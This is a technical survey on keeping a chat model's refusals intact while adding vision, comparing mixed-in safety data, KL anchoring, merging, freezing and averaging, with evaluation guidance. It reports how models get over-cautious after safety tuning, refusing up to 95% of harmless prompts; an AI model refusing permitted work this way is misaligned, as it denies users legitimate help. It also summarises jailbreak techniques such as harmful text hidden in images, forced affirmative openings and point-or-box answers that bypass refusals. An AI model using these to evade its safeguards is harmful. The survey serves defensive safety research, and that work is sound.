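Ordinary text examples can preserve a skill that image training would otherwise remove, but they seem to protect only the skills they cover. Pikabea and colleagues trained Salamandra-7B, a multilingual chat model, on English image data. Asked in German to describe a picture, it answered in German only 2.7% of the time. Adding about 5% as many text examples as image examples, spread over the last three training stages, raised the rate to 88.7%. When the text data contained no German, the rate was 5.4%. Adding all the text in the final stage raised it to only 24.5%.

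The mixture did little harm to visual ability. The score on AI2D, which asks questions about diagrams, rose from 74.0% to 75.4%, and the score on a test with everyday photographs fell from 57.0% to 54.3%. Refusals may need to be explicitly included in the training data, as German was. LLaVA's refusals weakened even though its training data include about 40,000 text conversations.

Kaczér and colleagues compared mixed-in text with a KL penalty on the same text-only models. Randomly chosen examples were worse than KL at preventing emergent misalignment, and they made answers less coherent, but they didn't stop the model from learning its new task. Choosing the examples more carefully gave the best results overall. For each example, they compared the loss of the aligned model with the average loss of several deliberately misaligned ones:

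score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents very low aligned losses from dominating. The highest-scoring examples are those the aligned model predicts well and the misaligned models predict badly. A vision-language developer could run a short trial without protection and score text examples by how much their loss has risen. Kaczér and colleagues removed refusals from the selected examples because they made answers to general questions less coherent. A developer who wants to preserve refusals should keep some of them.

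Safety examples with images lower the attack success rate (ASR) much more on images than on text. Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard, a safety dataset of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and answers, into LLaMA-2 Chat's visual instruction data. The image ASR fell from 96.2% to 3.1%, while the text ASR fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. Visual ability and XSTest refusals barely changed. On SIUO, where a harmless-looking image and question become dangerous together, the ASR was still 39.5%.

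Zong and colleagues got much better text results from the same dataset, VLGuard. When they mixed it into the training data for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 78.3% to 10.6% on AdvBench prompts that told the model to begin with "Absolutely, here's". Lee and colleagues' text average comes mostly from more varied jailbreaks, so VLGuard may teach a model to resist simple attacks but not elaborate ones. The scoring also differed, since Zong and colleagues looked for refusal phrases and Lee and colleagues used a classifier.

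Text-only safety examples have the opposite weakness. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on a text safety dataset along with ordinary image data, the ASR on the same AdvBench attack fell to 8.9%. On FigStep, which writes harmful requests inside pictures, it fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%, so adding written refusals alone is evidently not enough. Chakraborty and colleagues carried text safety training over to images much more successfully, but they also trained the model directly against harmful answers.

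### Safety tuning after vision-language training

Lee and colleagues also used VLGuard after vision-language training instead of during it. The text and image attack success rates both fell to 0.7%, the best result of any single training method in their paper. But the model then refused 73.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 19.6%, and its average visual score dropped from 64.3% to 42.3%.

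Almost all of the visual loss came from MME, a benchmark with two possible answers per question, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format rather than lost its ability to interpret images. On the other two benchmarks it lost only 5.2 and 2.8 points.

Including ordinary examples in the safety tuning avoids much of this damage. When Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, its refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 8.8% to 58.4%. When they added 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, refusals rose only to 19.2%, and 5,000 text-only examples worked equally well. With the LLaVA examples, the average visual score rose slightly, from 61.4% to 62.8%, and the ASR on VLGuard's unsafe pictures still fell from 72.6% to 0.2%. Lee and colleagues describe tuning on VLGuard alone, which probably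 explains much of the over-refusal they found.

Newer models can have the same problem. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rong and colleagues in which tuning on VLGuard raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusals of harmless MOSSBench prompts from 21.0% to 95.0%. Tuning on Think-in-Safety, another safety dataset, raised them to 64.0%.

Preference training with DPO was gentler but less effective. Lee and colleagues used Tulu-2 7B for this experiment because LLaMA-2 Chat had already been through preference training for safety. After vision-language training, the text ASR was 64.7% and the image ASR was 95.4%.

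| Preference data | Text ASR | Image ASR | XSTest refusals | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
| Text only | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
| With images | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |

The preferences with images improved safety more, even on text prompts. This suggests that safety learned from image prompts can carry over to text more easily than the reverse, but the two datasets differ in more than their images, so the images may not be the cause. The visual averages printed in the paper differ by up to 1.5 points from the means of its three scores, so small differences in the last column mean little.

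### Merging two vision-language models

Lee and colleagues recommend merging as the best compromise. They tuned one copy of the vision-trained LLaMA-2 model on VLGuard and another on 46,000 conversations about images. They then averaged the two copies' weights, with 40% from the VLGuard copy and 60% from the conversational one. The merged model had a text ASR of 0.3%, an image ASR of 0.7% and a visual score of 61.6%.

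This merge doesn't move the model back towards the original chat model. If θ_VL stands for the weights after vision-language training, s for the change made by safety tuning and c for the change made by the conversations, the merged weights are

0.4 (θ_VL + s) + 0.6 (θ_VL + c) = θ_VL + 0.4s + 0.6c

The merged model keeps all of the changes from vision-language training and adds 40% of the safety tuning, which seems to be enough for it to refuse harmful requests without all of the tuning's side effects. Merging is therefore a milder form of new safety training rather than a way to recover the old refusals.

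The result depends on the starting model. With Vicuna, safety tuning raised XSTest refusals from 25.3% to 92.8%, and merging lowered them to 31.1% while keeping both attack success rates near 1%. But the merged model's visual score was only 49.4%, compared with 61.1% before safety tuning. Lee and colleagues also chose the 4 to 6 ratio using the same benchmarks on which they reported the LLaMA-2 results, so the figures would probably be somewhat worse on a new test set.

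Two more complicated merging methods, TIES, which resolves conflicts between the two sets of changes, and DARE, which drops many of the changes and enlarges the rest, scored slightly below plain averaging. Merging the result again with the vision-trained Tulu-2 model raised the visual score to 63.2% and the text ASR to 1.1%.

### Averaging back towards the text model

To return to the chat model, a developer would average its weights θ⁰ with the vision-trained weights:

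θ = (1 − a) θ_VL + a θ⁰ = θ_VL − a (θ_VL − θ⁰)

Averaging with a = 0.5 undoes half of every change in the language model. The encoder and projector keep their trained weights, because the chat model has neither. L2-SP, which penalises distance from the original weights, mainly restricts changes that matter little to the image task. Averaging shrinks useful and useless changes by the same proportion, so it can easily damage visual ability. It also pairs the projector with a language model it wasn't trained with.

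Pikabea and colleagues averaged their multilingual model with the original Salamandra in this way. The share of captions in the requested language rose by an average of 12.5 points, mostly because Russian rose from 52.9% to 92.4%. The other four languages gained an average of 5.75 points. The AI2D score fell from 75.4% to 57.2%, and MMStar, a broader visual test, from 48.9% to 42.3%. They also tried 25% and 75% of the original model, and found no ratio that was best for both language and vision.

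A literature search found no study that averages a vision-language model's weights with those of its text model and reports an attack success rate, though one may exist. The available safety evidence comes from text models. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with the aligned original reduces the loss of safety from fine-tuning and restores most of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's ability to follow exact instructions. This result is promising for anchoring because the method needs no safety data or additional model.

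Two related methods for text models restore safety more selectively. *SafeMERGE* (2025) finds the layers whose safety has degraded and merges only those with the matching layers of a safety-tuned model. A developer could similarly average only the middle layers back towards the chat model, which might preserve more visual ability. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) adds a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned model's weights. This reduced harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. Neither method guarantees that the model will behave like the chat model on text, and image prompts need separate tests.

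### Softened targets as a control for KL

A method that reduces forgetting without using the original model can help show what a KL penalty contributes. Srivastava and colleagues tested one such method, called soft targets, which lowers the correct token's target probability from 1 to 1 − α and shares α equally among the other tokens in the vocabulary.

Label smoothing is equivalent to a forward KL penalty on the image answers with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model. Substituting the uniform distribution for p in the earlier formula, (correct token + λp)/(1 + λ), gives the softened target, with λ very close to α/(1 − α). A target of 0.9 for the correct token corresponds to λ = 0.11. The gradient vanishes once the model matches the softened target, instead of continuing to push the correct token's probability toward 1. A KL penalty toward the reference model on the same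 tokens also limits confidence this way, so if both methods preserve language equally well, the reference model's knowledge may not be responsible for the benefit.

Srivastava and colleagues followed the LLaVA recipe with Pythia 160M, a small text model without chat training.

| Training | Language score | Vision score | General image questions (VQAv2) | Reading text in images (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
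| Before vision-language training | 32.6 | no image input | no image input | no image input |
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.8 | 5.3 | 30.3 | 2.4 |
| LoRA | 30.9 | 2.4 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Softened targets | 29.8 | 10.6 | 32.7 | 6.9 |

Softened targets prevented nearly two thirds of the language loss and had the best vision score. LoRA preserved slightly more language ability but learned less about images. The language and vision scores are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the worst test and make the vision advantage of softened targets look like a doubling. With ordinary averages over the four visual tests, softened targets still lead with 17.8, compared with 14.7 for plain fine-tuning and 12.4 for LoRA.

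Softened targets failed when the model learned the visual tasks one after another. After the question-answering stage, Pythia 410M scored 44.2 on vision with plain fine-tuning, 37.5 with LoRA and 0.16 with softened targets. Its language score fell by 12.2, 1.2 and 14.7 points respectively. At every stage, the model lost more language ability with softened targets than with plain fine-tuning. Model size is unlikely to be the reason, because softened targets worked across the Pythia models when all the visual tasks were mixed together.

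The results suggest that the reference model may not be responsible for every improvement that comes with a KL penalty. Experiments on KL anchoring should therefore include a control run with softened image answers and no reference model. This control is less likely to match KL on refusals, because a uniform distribution contains no information about which requests to refuse. Srivastava and colleagues couldn't test this because the Pythia models had no safety training.

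### The methods side by side

In the table, the number before each arrow is for the comparison model, which normally had plain vision-language training, and the number after it is for the method. Only rows with the same letter are directly comparable. A dash means there is no suitable figure. Training times are for four H100s in groups A to C and two A100s in group D.

| Method | Group and source | Text ASR | Image ASR | Harmless prompts refused | Visual score | Extra training |
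|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data mixed in | A, Lee and colleagues | 54.4% → 44.8% | 96.2% → 3.1% | 19.6% → 21.2% | 64.3% → 64.1% | almost none |
| Safety tuning afterwards | A, Lee and colleagues | 54.4% → 0.7% | 96.2% → 0.7% | 19.6% → 73.2% | 64.3% → 42.3% | 1 hour |
| Merging two vision-language models | A, Lee and colleagues | 54.4% → 0.3% | 96.2% → 0.7% | — | 64.3% → 61.6% | two more tuning runs |
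| Freezing layers 6 to 14 | A, Lee and colleagues | 58.6% → 41.3% | 97.3% → 91.5% | 25.1% → 27.4% | 64.3% → 65.2% | none |
| DPO on text | B, Lee and colleagues | 64.7% → 40.9% | 95.4% → 90.8% | 14.4% → 18.8% | 65.3% → 63.4% | 18 hours |
| DPO with images | B, Lee and colleagues | 64.7% → 19.5% | 95.4% → 14.0% | 14.4% → 42.0% | 65.3% → 61.3% | 18 hours |
| Merging two vision-language models | C, Lee and colleagues | 58.7% → 0.8% | 97.3% → 1.1% | 25.3% → 31.1% | 61.1% → 49.4% | two more tuning runs |
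| Safety tuning with ordinary examples | D, Zong and colleagues | 26.5% → 6.0% | 72.6% → 0.2% | 8.8% → 19.2% | 61.4% → 62.8% | under 1 hour |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | D, Zong and colleagues | 26.5% → 31.0% | — | 8.8% → 12.0% | — | none |
| Freezing the whole text model | E, *ETA* | same as chat model | 7% to 44% | same as chat model on text | — | none |
| Averaging back towards the text model | F, Pikabea and colleagues | — | — | — | 75.4% → 57.2% | none |
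| Ordinary text data mixed in | F, Pikabea and colleagues | — | — | — | 74.0% → 75.4% | about 5% more examples |
| KL on image data | G, Irawan and colleagues | — | — | — | 59.2% → 55.7% | extra forward passes |
| Stored logits on safety prompts | H, Alssum and colleagues | 66.0% → 0.5% | no images | — | no images | a few hundred examples |
| EWC | H, Alssum and colleagues | 66.0% → 44.8% | no images | — | no images | estimating importances |

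Groups A, B and C use the same tests but start from LLaMA-2 Chat, Tulu-2 and Vicuna respectively. The freezing row in group A has its own baseline, which differs slightly from the others; the paper doesn't explain why. Group D uses the unsafe XSTest questions for text and VLGuard's unsafe pictures for images. In group E, the text entries follow from the frozen weights, and the image figures come from Llama 3.2 Vision, which has no unfrozen version for comparison. The visual scores in group F are for AI2D alone, and the averaging row starts from the model trained with mixed-in text. Group G's scores are for documents and text in images. Group H covers text models fine-tuned on mathematics, so its baseline is plain fine-tuning on that task.

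The best figures in the table come from training on new safety examples. Anchoring has no full row, because no study in the table applied a text-based KL penalty during vision-language training and then measured refusals. The stored-logits result is encouraging for anchoring on text prompts, but it does not cover images.

A literature search also found no experiment that ran anchoring, freezing and merging from the same chat model and measured refusals. Zhu and colleagues compared the closest set of methods. In LLaVA-OneVision, they tested partial freezing against LoRA, weight averaging, and a forward KL penalty towards the model as it was before each new skill. Averaging could preserve other abilities better than the KL penalty, but needed a different ratio for each task. The KL penalty reliably reduced forgetting, but sometimes limited learning of the new skill. LoRA often learned less.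 Training only the attention matrices, or only the gate and up matrices, matched or beat LoRA, averaging and the KL penalty. Attention-only training was also faster than LoRA, processing 1.46 examples per second compared with 1.27.

That comparison is somewhat biased towards partial freezing, because Zhu and colleagues applied KL and averaging to models in which they trained all the feed-forward matrices, which causes much more forgetting than training only the attention matrices. They didn't combine either method with attention-only training. They also used a finished vision-language model as the reference, rather than the original text model, and tested visual ability, not safety.

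### Choosing a method

If text behaviour must not change, for example because the chat model has already passed a safety review, the developer should freeze the whole text model. Image prompts still need their own safety training, which must change only the encoder, projector or added layers. If visual ability is then too low, the developer has to give up the guarantee that text behaviour stays the same.

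A developer who needs stronger visual ability and hasn't started training can combine methods. Mixing in safety examples with images is the best-supported way to protect image prompts without much over-refusal or visual loss. This left the text ASR at 44.8% in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so it makes sense to add a KL penalty on harmful text prompts. Freezing the middle layers adds no overhead and may help further, but the right layers could differ in another chat model. If memory is limited, training with LoRA lets the developer compute the KL penalty without a second copy of the model.

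Safety tuning with a few thousand ordinary examples is the most practical repair for a finished vision-language model, and takes about an hour for a 7-billion-parameter model. If the tuned model refuses too many harmless requests, merging it with a version that kept its visual ability can undo some of the over-refusal, though the Vicuna result shows that vision may still suffer. Averaging back towards the chat model makes sense mainly when there is no budget for training or no safety data. Each averaged version takes only minutes to make, so a developer can try several ratios and discard them all if the model becomes too much worse at reading diagrams and documents.

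## Setting the strength of the anchor and testing the result

Developers who use a KL penalty have to find a suitable weight, λ, by experiment, because published values don't transfer reliably. Kaczér and colleagues used 0.1, while Wang and colleagues used 3 for a penalty that covers only 50 tokens of the vocabulary. When Wang and colleagues varied λ, their model was safest at 3, and values above 5 began to interfere with the new task.

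### The order of work

1. Score the original chat model on every text test.
2. Write down how much loss is acceptable on each test.
3. Train several short runs with different values of λ, including zero, on perhaps a tenth of the image data.
4. Train the full model with the value that best meets the limits.
5. Test it on prompts that played no part in choosing λ.
6. Accept the model if it meets every limit. Otherwise, change one thing and return to step 3.

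Writing the limits down before training makes it harder to excuse a bad result later. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a drift test that also sets its bounds in advance. The model should pass only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within the limit. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a test with 20 prompts would rarely detect a change. The chat model has no visual scores, so the limits on visual ability have to be set relative to a run with λ = 0.

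Setting the penalty weight λ to 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 covers a wide range in four runs. Short runs can make a weak penalty look better than it is, because the model may still be losing its refusals when the run ends. Lee and colleagues tested their model every 400 steps and found that the text attack success rate (ASR) kept rising during vision-language training. If the ASR is still rising at the end of a short run, the full run needs a larger λ.

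### Setting a KL limit instead

The same λ can produce different amounts of drift. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. In some experiments, they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted the weight after each step:

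e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new λ = λ · (1 + 0.1e)

The weight λ changes by at most 2% per step, so a tenfold increase takes at least 117 steps. Because the KL starts at zero in vision-language training, this rule would lower λ at first. After 100 steps with almost no drift, λ would be at 13% of its starting value. A developer can prevent this by keeping λ fixed for the first few hundred steps or setting a minimum.

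Another rule adds to λ instead of multiplying it:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (KL − limit))

Here η sets how fast λ changes. If η is 0.5, the limit is 0.02 and the KL is 0.06, λ rises by 0.02. *ARES* (2025), a training method for multimodal reasoning models, uses a similar update to hold the KL at a chosen budget. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies the same idea to accuracy, raising λ whenever the model falls more than a set tolerance below its reference. A developer could do this with refusal rates, but would have to generate and judge responses throughout training.

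The KL limit must use the same units as the loss. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 8 nats over a 24-token continuation, which is about 0.33 nats per token. A limit of 8 nats per token would hardly restrict the model. You also can't predict the ASR from a KL limit alone. The short runs can show which KL keeps the ASR acceptable, and the automatic rule can then hold the full run to that value.

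An average KL can also hide serious failures. Suppose that on 475 of 500 harmful prompts the first token's distribution doesn't change, while on the other 25 the probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, as in the earlier example. The average KL at the first token is only 0.04. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove the general point and propose limiting the share of prompts that get much worse:

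share of safety examples with [loss now − reference model's loss > τ] ≤ α

The paper sets τ to 0.1 and α to 5%. Its method leaves the task gradient unchanged when the limit set by these values is not at risk, and otherwise makes the smallest correction needed to keep within it. The paper reports better results than earlier defences, but only in text models whose training data were half harmful. The method removes the need to choose λ, but the developer must still choose τ and α. A simpler precaution is to record the 95th percentile of the KL across prompts as well as the mean.

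### What to test

The text tests should include jailbreak wordings, where vision-language training does most of its damage. The developer should then repeat the requests with a blank or unrelated image. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, all from the text benchmark OR-Bench. They tested 17 models, some with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. The picture made the model clearly stricter in 10 settings and clearly looser in 7.

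Testing only harmful requests would have missed some of these changes. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 96.9% of harmful requests without the picture and 98.5% with it, much as Li and colleagues found, but its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the white picture in most settings, so either one is enough for routine testing.

*VLSBench* (2024) reports that in existing benchmarks of harmful pictures, the question often reveals what is dangerous in the picture, so a model can refuse without looking at it. Its 2,200 pairs of pictures and questions avoid this. A developer can check any other benchmark by asking the model the questions without their pictures and setting aside those it still refuses. The *MME-Safety* (2026) benchmark separately labels how well the harm is hidden in the picture and in the text.

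| Test | Suitable benchmarks | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | StrongREJECT, HarmBench, WildJailbreak | Plain requests miss much of the damage |
| Same text with an irrelevant image | OR-Bench, or the text tests above | Harmful requests alone don't reveal new over-refusal |
| Harm in the image | FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, *VLSBench*, *MME-Safety* | In older sets, the question may reveal the harm |
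| Over-refusal in text | XSTest, OR-Bench | The usual keyword scoring of XSTest misses unusual refusals |
| Over-refusal with images | MOSSBench | It has only 300 prompts |
| General visual ability | MMBench, SEED-Bench | Wrong answer formats can look like lost vision |
| Exact reading | OCRBench, TextVQA | A total score can hide errors in copying names and amounts |
| Text ability | IFEval, MMLU | Knowledge scores can stay level while writing gets worse |

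If the model can also mark places in a picture with points or boxes, those outputs need their own safety tests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports that five models often refused to answer a harmful question in text but complied when asked to answer it with a point or box. Across three kinds of harm, the average refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for points and boxes than for text.

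The last test is whether the model still refuses harmful requests after further training on harmless data. Developers can copy the recipe in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), which trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 GSM8K mathematics problems for one pass, using LoRA with rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.0002. It then tests the model on 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts, and repeats the experiment with five random seeds. The original chat model should go through the same training, to show how much of the loss in refusals would have happened anyway. The test should also cover training data other than mathematics, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusals also weaken after training on medical questions and general instructions. For a vision-language model, at least one of the datasets should contain images.

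### Choosing a judge

The choice of judge can affect a safety result as much as the model being tested. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the answers that people had labelled harmful. A classifier trained for the task caught 97%, but about a sixth of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

Changing the judge can even change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. The developer should use the same judge for every run, preferably not a search for refusal phrases, and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

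### Over-refusal after safety tuning

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, measured the rise in MOSSBench refusals from 21.0% to 95.0% mentioned earlier. The first four rows of the table are from their experiments and show ability scores on general visual tests. The last two are from *Visual Grounding Safety* and show ability scores on a test of pointing at objects.

| Model | Safety tuning | Harmless prompts refused | Ability |
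|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | VLGuard | 27.0% → 98.3% | 76.3% → 16.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | VLGuard | 21.0% → 95.0% | 78.0% → 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Think-in-Safety | 21.0% → 64.0% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | SafeGRPO | 21.0% → 20.0% | 78.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Refusals and harmless examples | 15.3% → 24.7% | 65.5% → 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Same, but without safety data answered in text | 15.3% → 55.0% | 65.5% → 68.2% |

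The ability column shows that the same model's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 91.9% to 5.6%, far worse than guessing. Rong and colleagues partly blame answers that no longer followed the required format. The tuning had damaged the model in general, so the 95.0% isn't a typical result of adding safety data. SafeGRPO avoided the problem with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for judging the picture and question together and refusing only if the combination was unsafe.

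Harmless examples made a large difference in the last two rows. Those rows also show why the test prompts should differ from the training data. With the full mixture, the model refused at most 5.3% of harmless prompts similar to its training examples, but its refusal rate on MOSSBench rose by more than nine points.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one trained on cleaned data and one with VLGuard mixed in. Their refusal rates make it possible to separate better judgement from greater caution. Signal detection theory does this with

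d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A larger d′ means the model distinguishes better between harmful and harmless requests.

| Version and input | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data, text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 |
| Cleaned data, blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 |
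| VLGuard mixed in, text only | 87.2% | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| VLGuard mixed in, blank image | 95.4% | 71.9% | 1.11 |

VLGuard made the model refuse both kinds of these requests more often without making it better at telling them apart. Lee and colleagues found almost no rise in XSTest refusals when they mixed in the same dataset, though with a different chat model. A good XSTest score therefore does not rule out over-refusal.

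### When two settings really differ

An ASR measured on a limited number of prompts is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p on n independent prompts as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% on 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/500) = 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 7.4% to 12.6%.

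Suppose another value of λ gives 13%. If the two models answered different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.34² + 1.50²) = 2.0 points. The interval for the three-point difference would run from −0.9 to 6.9, so the developer couldn't tell the settings apart.

Using the same prompts for both models usually gives a more precise comparison. Suppose both models answer 40 of the prompts harmfully, the first model alone answers another 10, and the second alone another 25. The rates are still 10% and 13%, but the standard error of the difference is now

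√(10 + 25 − (25 − 10)²/500) / 500 = 1.2 points

The interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's test, which uses only the 35 prompts where the models differ, gives a p-value of 0.017.

Four values of λ allow six such comparisons, and the more comparisons there are, the more likely it is that at least one difference will look significant by chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) corrects for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, the threshold is 0.008, and the difference above is no longer significant.

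The formula is unreliable when the ASR is close to zero. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) uses for tests with 70 attacks, gives an upper limit of 3.7% for no harmful answers to 100 prompts and 0.8% for none to 500.

Several wordings of one request aren't independent. If a developer puts 50 requests into ten jailbreak templates each, the 500 prompts provide much less information than 500 separate requests. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles both paired and grouped prompts.

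These formulas leave out uncertainty from the judge and from training. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small once the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt were included. A developer can estimate the variation from training by repeating one short run with a new seed. If the results for two values of λ differ by no more than the results for the two seeds, the difference is weak evidence for either value.

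### A worked run

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer is adding vision to a chat model and has mixed the same image safety data into every run. The developer recorded the text model's scores and set the limits before training began.

| Measure | Text model | Limit | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL per token, unseen prompts | 0 | none | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
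| ASR, text (500 prompts) | 8.0% | 5 points above text model | 41.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| ASR, same text with blank image | — | 5 points above text model | 46.2% | 26.4% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| ASR, harm in image (500) | — | 20% | 15.8% | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| Harmless text refused (250) | 12.0% | 5 points above text model | 9.6% | 10.4% | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Harmless image prompts refused (300) | — | 25% | 17.0% | 17.3% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
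| General visual score | — | 2 points below λ = 0 | 65.0% | 64.8% | 64.3% | 61.2% |
| Exact reading (1,000) | — | 3 points below λ = 0 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 70.8% | 63.5% |
| Following exact instructions | 60.0% | 5 points below text model | 52.1% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 59.7% |

The runs with λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 fail on harmful text. With λ = 1, the text ASR is 2 points above the text model's. The two models differ on 26 prompts, so the interval for the increase is 0 to 4 points, which is within the 5-point limit.

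Raising λ to 10 lowers the text ASR by another 1.4 points, but the interval runs from −0.4 to 3.2, so the improvement may be due to chance. Exact reading falls by 7.3 points, more than three standard errors, so the developer chooses λ = 1.

In the full run, however, the text ASR reaches 15.2%, because the longer training weakened refusals further. The developer repeats the full run with λ = 3. The text ASR is now 9.6%, and the other scores stay within their limits on a new set of prompts. Further training on GSM8K raises the text ASR to 16.4%, compared with 15.0% for the original chat model after the same training, and the developer accepts the model.

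### When a test fails

| Fault | Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low KL but high ASR | KL is near zero on the penalty's prompts, but the model answers harmful ones | The prompts lack harmful requests or jailbreaks, the average hides a few failures, or the reference is already damaged | Check KL by prompt and at the first tokens, add the missing prompts, and confirm that the reference is the original chat model |
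| Safe text but unsafe images | The model refuses typed requests but helps with harmful pictures | The penalty covers only text | Add harmful pictures with refusals, and harmless pictures with the same questions |
| Lost OCR accuracy | The model rounds amounts or "corrects" unusual names | The text model's preference for likely wording has spread to copying | Lower λ, remove any KL term on image answers, and add documents to the training data |
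| Rising over-refusal | The model refuses more harmless prompts, perhaps only when there is an image | Too few harmless examples resemble the harmful ones | Add such examples in both text and images, with full answers |
| Refusals vanish after later tuning | ASR is low at release but rises after harmless training | The later training has no anchor, and copied refusals may not last | Keep the penalty and safety examples in later training, then test again |

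The wording of refusals can also help with over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment that gave 1,024 safety examples to Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 24% of the safe XSTest questions when the examples contained only refusal statements, and 71% when they contained only the reasons for refusing. Its compliance with harmful AdvBench requests rose only from 1% to 3%. Adding more refusal statements made over-refusal worse, as the share of safe questions answered fell from 48% with 256 statements to 24% with 1,024.

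If refusals don't survive later fine-tuning, a larger λ is unlikely to help, because it only holds the model closer to a reference that may be just as fragile. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models that moved further from their reference during safety training were safer after later fine-tuning, within the range of KL that kept them helpful. A developer who expects others to fine-tune the model could therefore give the chat model more safety training first, then use the result as the reference for vision-language training.
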